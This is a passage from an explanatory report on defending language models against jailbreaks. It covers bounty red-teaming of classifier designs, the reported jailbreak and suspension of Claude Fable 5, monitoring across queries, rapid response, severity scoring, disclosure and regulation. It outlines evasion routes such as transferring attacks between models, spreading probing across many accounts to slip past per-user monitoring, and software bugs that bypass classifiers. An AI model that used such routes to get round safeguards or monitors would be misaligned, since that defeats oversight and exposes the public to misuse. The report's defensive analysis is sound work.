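Attacks might also transfer between probes, even though each probe's weights fit only one model. In the proof by Gupta and colleagues, two networks with the same behaviour have internal representations that differ by a rotation. A probe on the second network could compensate for the rotation and give every text the same score as a probe on the first. Any wording that got past one probe would then get past the other. Cunningham and colleagues did not test whether attacks transfer between probes on real models.

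### What the red-teamers found

The team tested four designs by paying outsiders to attack them. Participants had access to the protected model and eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the round. An automated grader counted an answer as a success if it scored at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

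| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Attacks that worked on all eight questions | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 | 3.5 |

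Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took its discoverer 30 hours. The system used about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier, the most compute-intensive of the four designs, and less than a twenty-eighth as much as the old system. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

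The differences between the newer designs are too small to rank them with confidence. At the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. The evidence that the newer designs as a group improve on the old one is stronger. Red-teamers found eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on the newer designs, whereas the old design's rate would have produced about 19.

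For the last two designs, the researchers changed four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, which should have made the attackers more effective. The designs also protected different Claude models, but Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little because earlier work had found that the classifier largely determines how robust the whole system is.

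A bounty programme also reaches only some of the people who might attack a system. No participant found an attack on the two-stage version that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, which needed substantial effort and automated tools. The researchers report no such success against the final system, but the earlier jailbreaks are a reason to be cautious when a bounty programme finds none.

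The paper's report that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system also depends on what "universal" means. The paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on most of the target questions in a field, but this result counts only attacks that worked on all eight. The one high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six, which would satisfy the paper's own definition and meets the three-quarters threshold in FAR.AI's comparison of flagship models.

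These participants attacked the protected system directly and could learn from each refusal. Someone who brings a finished jailbreak from another model has no such chance to adjust it, which helps defenders worried about transfer. But the results apply only to the subjects in the rules. A classifier trained to detect questions about weapons does nothing about fraud or harassment unless its developer adds rules and examples for those.

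Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the software around a classifier can work as jailbreaks. Even a perfect classifier can't catch traffic that bypasses it because of a configuration error, so they recommend testing the whole system as well as the classifier.

### How often the system refuses

To measure refusals, the team ran the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, in a shadow deployment, which scores live exchanges without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, or fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges the probe passed on.

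Anthropic compares this refusal rate with the first published system's 0.38%, a drop of 87%. The drop is only about a third when compared with the team's own rebuilt version of the old design, which refused 0.073% of traffic. The exchange classifier and the two-stage version refused slightly less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. These figures come from different models and periods, so small differences may mean little. The large reduction in compute is much clearer than any recent drop in refusals.

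### The safety margin around Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers for requests related to hacking.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set these classifiers to block ambiguous requests as well as those it considered dangerous. A request to find security flaws, for example, could come from an attacker or from the software's owner. The classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. This margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any of the company's earlier models.

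Suppose requests are rated for danger from 0 to 100, those above 80 are dangerous, and a jailbreak makes any request look 20 points safer than it is. If the classifier blocks everything that looks to be above 75, the jailbreak lets through requests up to 95. If the classifier blocks everything that looks to be above 50, the same jailbreak lets through requests only up to 70, none of which are dangerous. But the lower threshold also blocks all the ordinary requests between 50 and 75.

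Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past the safeguards, which led to a temporary suspension of the model. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This evidence suggests that the jailbreak reached the margin but none of the abilities that set Fable 5 apart.

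Anthropic made that assessment of its own product, although it says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. A margin also helps only against jailbreaks that move the boundary a little. A jailbreak that makes a very dangerous request look completely ordinary would get past the margin, and a universal jailbreak would do so for a whole class of requests. When it published its account on 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it said making any model fully robust is probably impossible.

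The company responded by training a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledges that such refusals frustrate users, but does not say how common they are. Programmers and security staff are probably affected most, because their normal work looks most like an attack. The disruption is reduced because the system tells users when the classifiers block a request and sends the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and because trusted organisations can use Mythos 5 with fewer restrictions.

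### Holding a model back until its safeguards are ready

A developer that doesn't trust its classifiers can also delay a model's release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argues that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. He also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with development.

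The essay also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, separate from the release pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, explains that the training delay is meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. She also reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

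Pausing general release prevents outsiders from trying jailbreaks on the new model, including ones developed on other models. It doesn't protect models that are already public, and it helps in the long run only if the filters improve in the meantime.

OpenAI makes a similar decision at several points before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages, which are research, use by its own staff and release to outside users. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

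Before staff can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, the company runs more safety tests and studies the alerts from staff use. Outside organisations also test its most capable models and their protections against misuse. Staff use can reveal problems while the company can still fix them privately, but employees doing their jobs are unlikely to try as many jailbreaks as the public will.

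The reviews have delayed at least one release. OpenAI says it held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that its stricter demands for evidence slow releases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had classed Astra as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity ability. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards at that level, so a jailbreak rate that was acceptable for a weaker model may be too high for Astra.

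## What can monitoring and shared reporting do after release?

Tests before release can't find every weakness, because users and attackers keep trying new things. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) therefore argues that developers must keep monitoring a system and adapting its defences after release. A proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, supports this argument by showing that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt, as recounted in Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* The remaining attacks may still be very hard to find, but developers should expect some to succeed and need a way to notice them.

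### What a single request does not reveal

Monitoring can draw on records of many exchanges, whereas a safety classifier checks one exchange as it happens. Much of this monitoring runs after the model has answered, which allows slower analysis. By then the user already has the answer, so the operator can only limit what happens next, for instance by closing the account or blocking the technique. Anthropic uses this kind of offline monitoring for Claude Fable 5, alongside classifiers, safety training and access controls.

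Such records reveal repeated probing. Someone developing an attack on a hosted model usually fails many times first, as participants in Anthropic's bounty programme did. A long series of failed attempts from one account is noticeable, even though each attempt may look unremarkable.

Other patterns appear only across accounts, such as the coordinated copying of Claude that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies.

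An operator can also search its records for known attacks, such as jailbreaks posted on a public forum or described in another company's report, looking for the same wording and close variations. Old attacks are worth including because they may still work on newer models. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

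### Detection across a user's queries

This kind of detection began with image classifiers. In 2019, Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed keeping a record of each customer's recent pictures and comparing each new picture with the earlier ones. An attacker who builds an adversarial example by trial and error sends many near-copies of one picture, while most customers send varied pictures. The detector flags an account when its pictures become too alike, so it doesn't have to recognise any single picture as an attack.

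Chatbots are harder to monitor because honest users also repeat and rephrase their questions. An operator can instead add up weak signs of an attack for each user. Suppose a classifier marks some requests as borderline, which is not enough to block them. An honest user with a technical job gets this mark on 10% of requests, and someone probing for a jailbreak gets it on 40%. After 50 requests, the honest user has 5 marks on average and the attacker has 20. If the requests are independent and the operator investigates everyone with at least 13 marks, it will catch about 98.7% of these attackers and investigate about one in 1,000 of these honest users.

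On a large service, one in 1,000 is still a lot of people, so a flag like this is a better reason to investigate an account than to close it. The drawback of investigating is that the operator has to keep and read private conversations, most of them innocent.

An attacker can weaken the method by using several accounts. If the same 50 requests are split evenly across ten accounts, each account makes five requests and gets two marks on average. About 8% of honest users would also have at least two marks after five requests, so the operator can't investigate them all. It first has to work out that the ten accounts belong together.

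Transferred attacks are even harder to detect this way, because the attacker has already made the failed attempts on another model, perhaps on a private computer, and may need only one or two requests to the target. Detection across queries therefore works best against attacks developed on the target itself. It complements defences such as PubDef, which resist transferred attacks but not attackers who can send many queries. A transferred jailbreak can be detected later if many people start using it, because their prompts will resemble one another.

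None of this is possible for a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, whose developer has no records of how people use it.

### Rapid response

When monitoring or an outside report reveals a new jailbreak, the developer may have only a handful of examples, too few to train an ordinary classifier. *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) studies a method in which a language model uses these examples to write many more, with the same technique but different harmful requests and wording. The developer then trains a classifier on the enlarged collection.

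The method is meant to shorten the time for which attacks work, on the assumption that some will get through. Its success depends on the generated examples. If they are too similar, the classifier will learn a narrow pattern and miss the next variation.

The collection also needs harmless examples that look like the attack. Suppose a jailbreak disguises a dangerous request as a scene from a play. If every play in the training data hides a dangerous request, the classifier may start blocking harmless requests for help with plays.

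Developers now treat responding quickly as part of their defence. Anthropic has said it will begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and that it is setting up a team to watch the main channels for reports around the clock.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 for all users after a reported jailbreak. It had released both models on 9 June, and researchers at Amazon then got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the matter with US officials.

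On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone, three days after their release.

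The government was concerned that a publicly available model had become a tool for expert hacking. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" and said it had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough. If the officials were right about the danger, they had a good case for acting quickly, since they could later lift a suspension but not undo a successful cyberattack.

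Anthropic's account is very different. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. The source also said Anthropic never refused to fix anything. In its public statement, the company described the finding as a narrow potential jailbreak and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all releases of new frontier models.

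Several security experts also thought the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Fortune (2026) reported that she found the technique easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she said the researchers had found the flaws by asking questions that defenders would normally ask.

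Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) adds that the security expert Alex Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved, thought the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Dozens of experts signed an open letter against the order. CyberScoop reports that the signatories considered models of this class "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good" compared with other leading models.

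In Anthropic's later tests, weaker models from three companies matched Fable 5 on the tasks in Amazon's report, which supports the critics on this point. The tests compared the models' abilities and did not test transfer. Anthropic had already said in its June statement that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass.

The tests do not show whether the technique could have unlocked something more dangerous with other requests. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government for two weeks and concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos. The government had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared, so the official case was hard for outsiders to assess.

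The government allowed Mythos 5 to return to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic has not published how it made the training examples for this classifier, but the classifier did what rapid response is meant to do, in less than three weeks.

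If a system blocks 99% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. Detection across queries would also help, because 100 attempts at a known technique are much easier to notice than one.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

During the dispute, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious the finding was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The draft has four criteria:

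| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up |
| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
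| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

The four scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is level 0 regardless of its other scores. Assessors may raise the final level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but may not lower it.

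The scale compares what a jailbreak enables with what existing tools can do, so the same behaviour can get a different score later. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw when no other tool could would have scored high. Every scanner can now detect Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be level 0 today.

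The Amazon finding would also score at or near zero for capability gain based on Anthropic's evidence, but much higher based on the officials' description. Using the scale would not have settled that disagreement, but it would have focused both sides on what the jailbroken model can do that other tools can't, which they could test.

The criteria don't include the number of models affected. Breadth counts the tasks and targets a technique works on, so it measures how universal a jailbreak is but not how well it transfers. Two jailbreaks could get the same score even if one worked on a single model and the other worked on models from five companies.

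Transfer might even lower a score. Capability gain depends on what attackers can already do, and the draft counts other AI models among their existing tools. If the same jailbreak unlocks a dangerous ability in five models, someone assessing one of them might reason that attackers could get that ability from the other four. Assessors may raise the level to avoid this mistake, but the listed reasons for doing so don't mention transfer. A simple remedy would be to publish a list of affected models next to the score, as software advisories do for affected products.

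Resilient Cyber raises two other objections. First, the score does not reflect where a model is used, although a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that can change a company's live systems. Second, the companies writing the scale also make the models it will grade. The article's author would prefer an independent body to run it, and is a founding member of one candidate, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System from the security organisation OWASP.

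The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic's partners. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

### Getting a report to every affected company

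When an attack transfers, a fix by one company leaves the others exposed. Suppose people use a new jailbreak against each company ten times on the first day, and the number doubles each day. A company that hears about the jailbreak and blocks it after three days will have faced 70 uses, while one that hears nothing and takes ten days to find it will have faced 10,230.

The person who discovers the jailbreak usually has to tell each company separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. The number of questions ranged from 7 on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. The paper found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and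 Longpre, 2026), the announcement of their own reporting system, estimates that filling in the forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting any kind of security flaw. Only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaks, and only three of the 11 accepted reports about them.

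In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager who has found universal jailbreaks in several models, emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) to report one. He included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. He and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, describe the incident in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), which found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

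Even those two companies' programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's terms forbid them to disclose a jailbreak outside the programme without express consent, even after the company has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such terms leave it unclear whether a participant may warn a second company about an attack that also works on its model. Defenders could then share the least information about the jailbreaks that transfer most easily between models.

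Confidentiality has a legitimate purpose, since publishing a working jailbreak before anyone has fixed it would help attackers. The objection is to terms that never expire and make no exception for telling other affected companies. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 shows that a developer can take reports without such terms. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers may tell other companies about the same jailbreak. But the programme pays no rewards and covers only cyber risks.

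Google, by contrast, has said that disclosure programmes are not the right solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It asks users to report problems through its products. Its policy also says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

Google is probably right that no company can eliminate jailbreaks, but a company can often block a particular technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that some methods can stop a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, and Anthropic's new classifier took less than three weeks. The point about a user's own session is reasonable for rude or embarrassing answers but much weaker for instructions that someone could use to harm other people.

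Barton-Cooper and Gleave also found that Google's reporting buttons have no place to describe an attack method. Both find jailbreaks professionally and stand to benefit from better reporting channels, but most of their complaints concern published terms that anyone can check.

Companies may have other reasons not to invite reports. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a danger could help people who later sue the developer for negligence. Sharing reports with competitors also reveals a company's weaknesses.

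### Channels that already exist

The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement that lets its members share information about jailbreaks and defences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the agreement. Sharing defences could help as much as sharing attacks. In FAR.AI's tests for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, two of the four flagship models resisted the attacks and two did not, so some companies evidently have protections that others could adopt.

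FLARE-AI, a system built by Longpre and colleagues, is meant to reduce the work of reporting. It has six required questions and up to 30 in total, and it produces a machine-readable report in a standard format. The system suggests recipients based on the report's contents, including the model named, and the user chooses which developers, security agencies and databases should receive it.

When FLARE-AI launched as a demonstration in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly from it. It also relies on reporters to know which models are affected. The researchers leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data for later work, though reporters are least likely to know who else is at risk in these cases.

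The US government has planned a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but the order behind it does not mention jailbreaks. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed the Treasury and other agencies to form the clearinghouse within 30 days, with voluntary help from the AI industry. It is meant to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. Anthropic has promised to take part and, as a separate commitment, to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. Neither promise ensures that a warning about a transferable jailbreak will reach another AI company.

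### How far the comparison with software goes

Software companies have dealt with shared flaws for decades. Since 1988 CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has accepted reports of vulnerabilities, contacted the affected companies and helped them agree on an embargo, a period in which nobody publishes the details. The centre publishes an advisory once the companies have released fixes, and no single company can keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

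These embargoes are getting shorter as AI makes software flaws easier to find. In November, Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it was cutting its usual 90-day embargo to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar independent organisation for jailbreaks. It would grade each report, tell all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, and later publish how long each company took to fix its model.

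This organisation would find it harder to know whom to tell than one that handles flaws in ordinary software. When a software component is faulty, companies can check whether their programs contain it. Two AI models can share a weakness without sharing any component, so somebody has to try the attack on each model. The organisation would need either permission to test many companies' models or companies willing to test their own.

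Fixes for AI vulnerabilities are also less precise than software patches. A patch usually removes a specific error without causing most users trouble, while a new classifier blocks a technique most of the time, may miss variations, and can block harmless requests. Each company would have to decide how many wrongly blocked requests to accept, so the same report could lead to strong protection at one company and weak protection at another.

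Some evaluators therefore apply the rules of software security only to certain jailbreaks. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats a weakness as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, if it could soon lead to concrete harm, and if a feasible technical fix exists. Universal jailbreaks can meet these criteria. The nonprofit puts most other problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category.

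Sharing a jailbreak is also riskier than sharing many software flaws, because the report may contain text that anyone can copy and use. If each recipient had an independent 1% chance of leaking the report, sending it to 12 organisations would carry about an 11% chance of at least one leak. A coordinator could reduce this risk by sending the full text only to companies whose models had failed a test.

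Ending an embargo is the most difficult part. In software, publishing a vulnerability is fairly safe once most users have installed the patch. But a jailbreak may keep working on downloaded copies of open-weight models long after every hosted model has a fix, and no waiting period will change that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that confidentiality agreements keep covering full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay.

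## What do security standards and laws ask for at each stage?

Governments and standards bodies have turned many of these defences into official advice, and the European Union has made a few of them law. For a defender worried about transfer, it matters a great deal whether a document requires evidence that a defence works or only that it exists. Zou and colleagues trained a version of Mistral 7B against attacks. It would satisfy a checklist that requires adversarial training, but jailbreaks transferred from another model still succeeded against it 68.7% of the time.

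### From shared guidelines to a European standard

In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidelines for secure AI development, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. They divide the work into design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance, and most later documents follow a similar order.

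The UK government built on the 2023 guidelines in January 2025 with a voluntary code of practice containing 13 principles. ETSI, a European standards body, then issued a technical specification, also with 13 principles, which Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* says expand into 72 trackable items. In December 2025 ETSI adopted a full European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*. Like the specification, it covers five phases, the last of which is end of life, when the operator has to dispose of the model and its data securely. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to both the 2023 guidelines and the UK code.

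Several provisions of the UK code cover weaknesses that spread through data or reused models. Developers who train on public data should record the URL of each page and when they collected it. Organisations that plan to use a released model have to rerun evaluations on it themselves. A major update counts as a new version and needs new security tests.

Many of the standard's provisions use the word "shall", but they bind only organisations that claim to follow it. European countries had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any conflicting national standards. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian standards body's entry for the same document, doesn't link it to any EU directive or regulation. A company therefore probably can't show that it complies with EU law just by following the standard.

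Neither the 13 principles nor the ETSI standard's list of defined terms mentions transfer between models. The UK code requires security testing before release and recommends independent testers, but sets no maximum success rate for attacks. A developer could find that many attacks work and still have followed the testing principle, although the principle on managing risks would then require it to deal with the result. ETSI has published a separate guide to checking whether a system meets the standard.

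### Guidance on data

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published voluntary joint guidance on securing the data that organisations use to train and run AI. It advises organisations to choose reliable sources, track where data came from, verify files with hashes and use digital signatures to authenticate changes. It also covers poisoned web datasets, including the expired domains that Carlini and colleagues studied.

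The guidance can help with weaknesses that enter several models through the same data, but not with a jailbreak that works on two models because they learned similar things from clean data. Most of its advice is about which measures an organisation should have in place, but these don't help if they aren't used. Carlini and colleagues, for example, found that few download scripts checked the published hashes.

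### Where transfer appears by name

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks and defences, is also voluntary and has a section on transfer. It warns that because universal triggers can transfer, open-weight models give attackers a practical way to attack closed ones. It suggests limiting how many queries a user can make and how much detail the model returns, which makes the model harder to copy, but adds that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around such measures. An attacker who already has a suitable open-weight stand-in doesn't need to copy the target.

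The taxonomy also has the clearest advice on evidence. It says researchers who propose a defence should try to break it themselves, because a defence has to work against attacks nobody has thought of yet. Vassilev and colleagues also want researchers to measure a defence's drawbacks as well as its benefits. If defence A stops 90% of attacks and keeps accuracy at 90%, while B stops 95% and keeps accuracy at 85%, neither is better overall, and an organisation has to choose according to its needs. A third defence that scored 85% on both measures would be a poor choice, because A does better on both.

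Tests should include crude attacks as well as sophisticated ones. The taxonomy describes a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had altered to fool it. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring rather than the mathematical methods common in the research literature.

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attackers' goals and methods against AI systems, run by the US nonprofit MITRE and modelled on its older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. Its listed techniques include building a stand-in model and transferring attacks from it. In one of its cases, researchers trained a stand-in model of ProofPoint's email protection system and used what they learned to get past the real one.

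ATLAS suggests defences but imposes no duties and requires no evidence that they work. It is most useful for checking whether a testing plan omits a known kind of attack. A plan that covered every ATLAS entry could still have gaps. Foundjem and colleagues took 26 of their 93 threats from ATLAS and found others missing from it, including ways to steal commercial language models through their public interfaces.

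### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding, but its main security duties for AI systems do not apply yet. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in regulated products. These systems must maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned data, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples.

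These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety law. This was partly because the technical standards were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that work on them continues.

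The duties will not apply to systems put on the market before those dates unless their designs change significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An older system could therefore keep a known weakness without breaching Article 15, even if the same attack led other companies to strengthen their newer systems.

Article 15 requires a result, but it sets no numerical limit on how often an attack may succeed and doesn't mention transfer. Article 25, postponed to the same dates, will help more with inherited weaknesses. It requires many suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and technical access they will give the provider. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

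Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must carry out and document adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties began in August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, but developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply.

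Article 55 requires evidence from tests, but it doesn't specify which attacks to use or mention transfer. A developer could therefore do its own adversarial testing without trying jailbreaks that had worked on competitors' models. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, adds that safeguards should withstand attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning.

### A ban that took effect in December 2026

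The newest EU rule comes closest to requiring a defence that works. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited providers from supplying AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also prohibits them from supplying systems that lack reasonable safeguards and could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material.

The regulation's introductory text lists possible safeguards from every stage, including data cleaning, refusal training, content filters and abuse detection. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned output. The assessment takes account of known or reasonably foreseeable ways to get around the safeguards without significant technical modification. If someone gets around them, the provider must take reasonable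 corrective measures. What is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, for instance as open source.

Introductory text guides courts but does not create duties by itself, and nobody has yet tested this passage in court. It could still matter for transfer, because if a published jailbreak works on several image generators, another company would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen its use on theirs. The text also says the ban on child abuse material should not prevent legitimate red-teaming to check compliance where national law permits it.

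The Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office new ways to check some systems itself. The office can appoint independent experts, order companies to provide access to their systems, and require them to keep documents.

### The advice by stage

The first three columns of advice in the table are voluntary. The AI Act is binding, but the only AI Act duties listed here that currently apply are those for systemic-risk models.

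| Stage | NIST taxonomy | UK code and ETSI standard | Joint data guidance | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Check hashes and filter out suspicious data | Record where public data came from and when | Choose reliable sources, track their history and verify files | High-risk systems: counter data poisoning (postponed) |
| Training | Train the model to resist attacks; treat outside models as untrusted | Secure the supply chain; rerun evaluations on reused models; test before release | Authenticate changes to data and control access | High-risk systems: counter poisoned components (postponed). Systemic-risk models: adversarial testing (applies now) |
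| Deployment | Detect harmful exchanges, limit queries and plan for the model to fail | Operators test the system before use and tell users about its limits | Encrypt data and store them securely | High-risk systems: resist adversarial examples (postponed). Systemic-risk models: protect the model and its infrastructure (applies now) |
| Monitoring | Log use, respond to attacks and keep testing | Analyse logs, issue updates and retest after major changes | Watch for changes in the data and reassess risks | High-risk systems: follow a monitoring plan (in practice, once the high-risk rules apply). Systemic-risk models: report serious incidents (applies now) |

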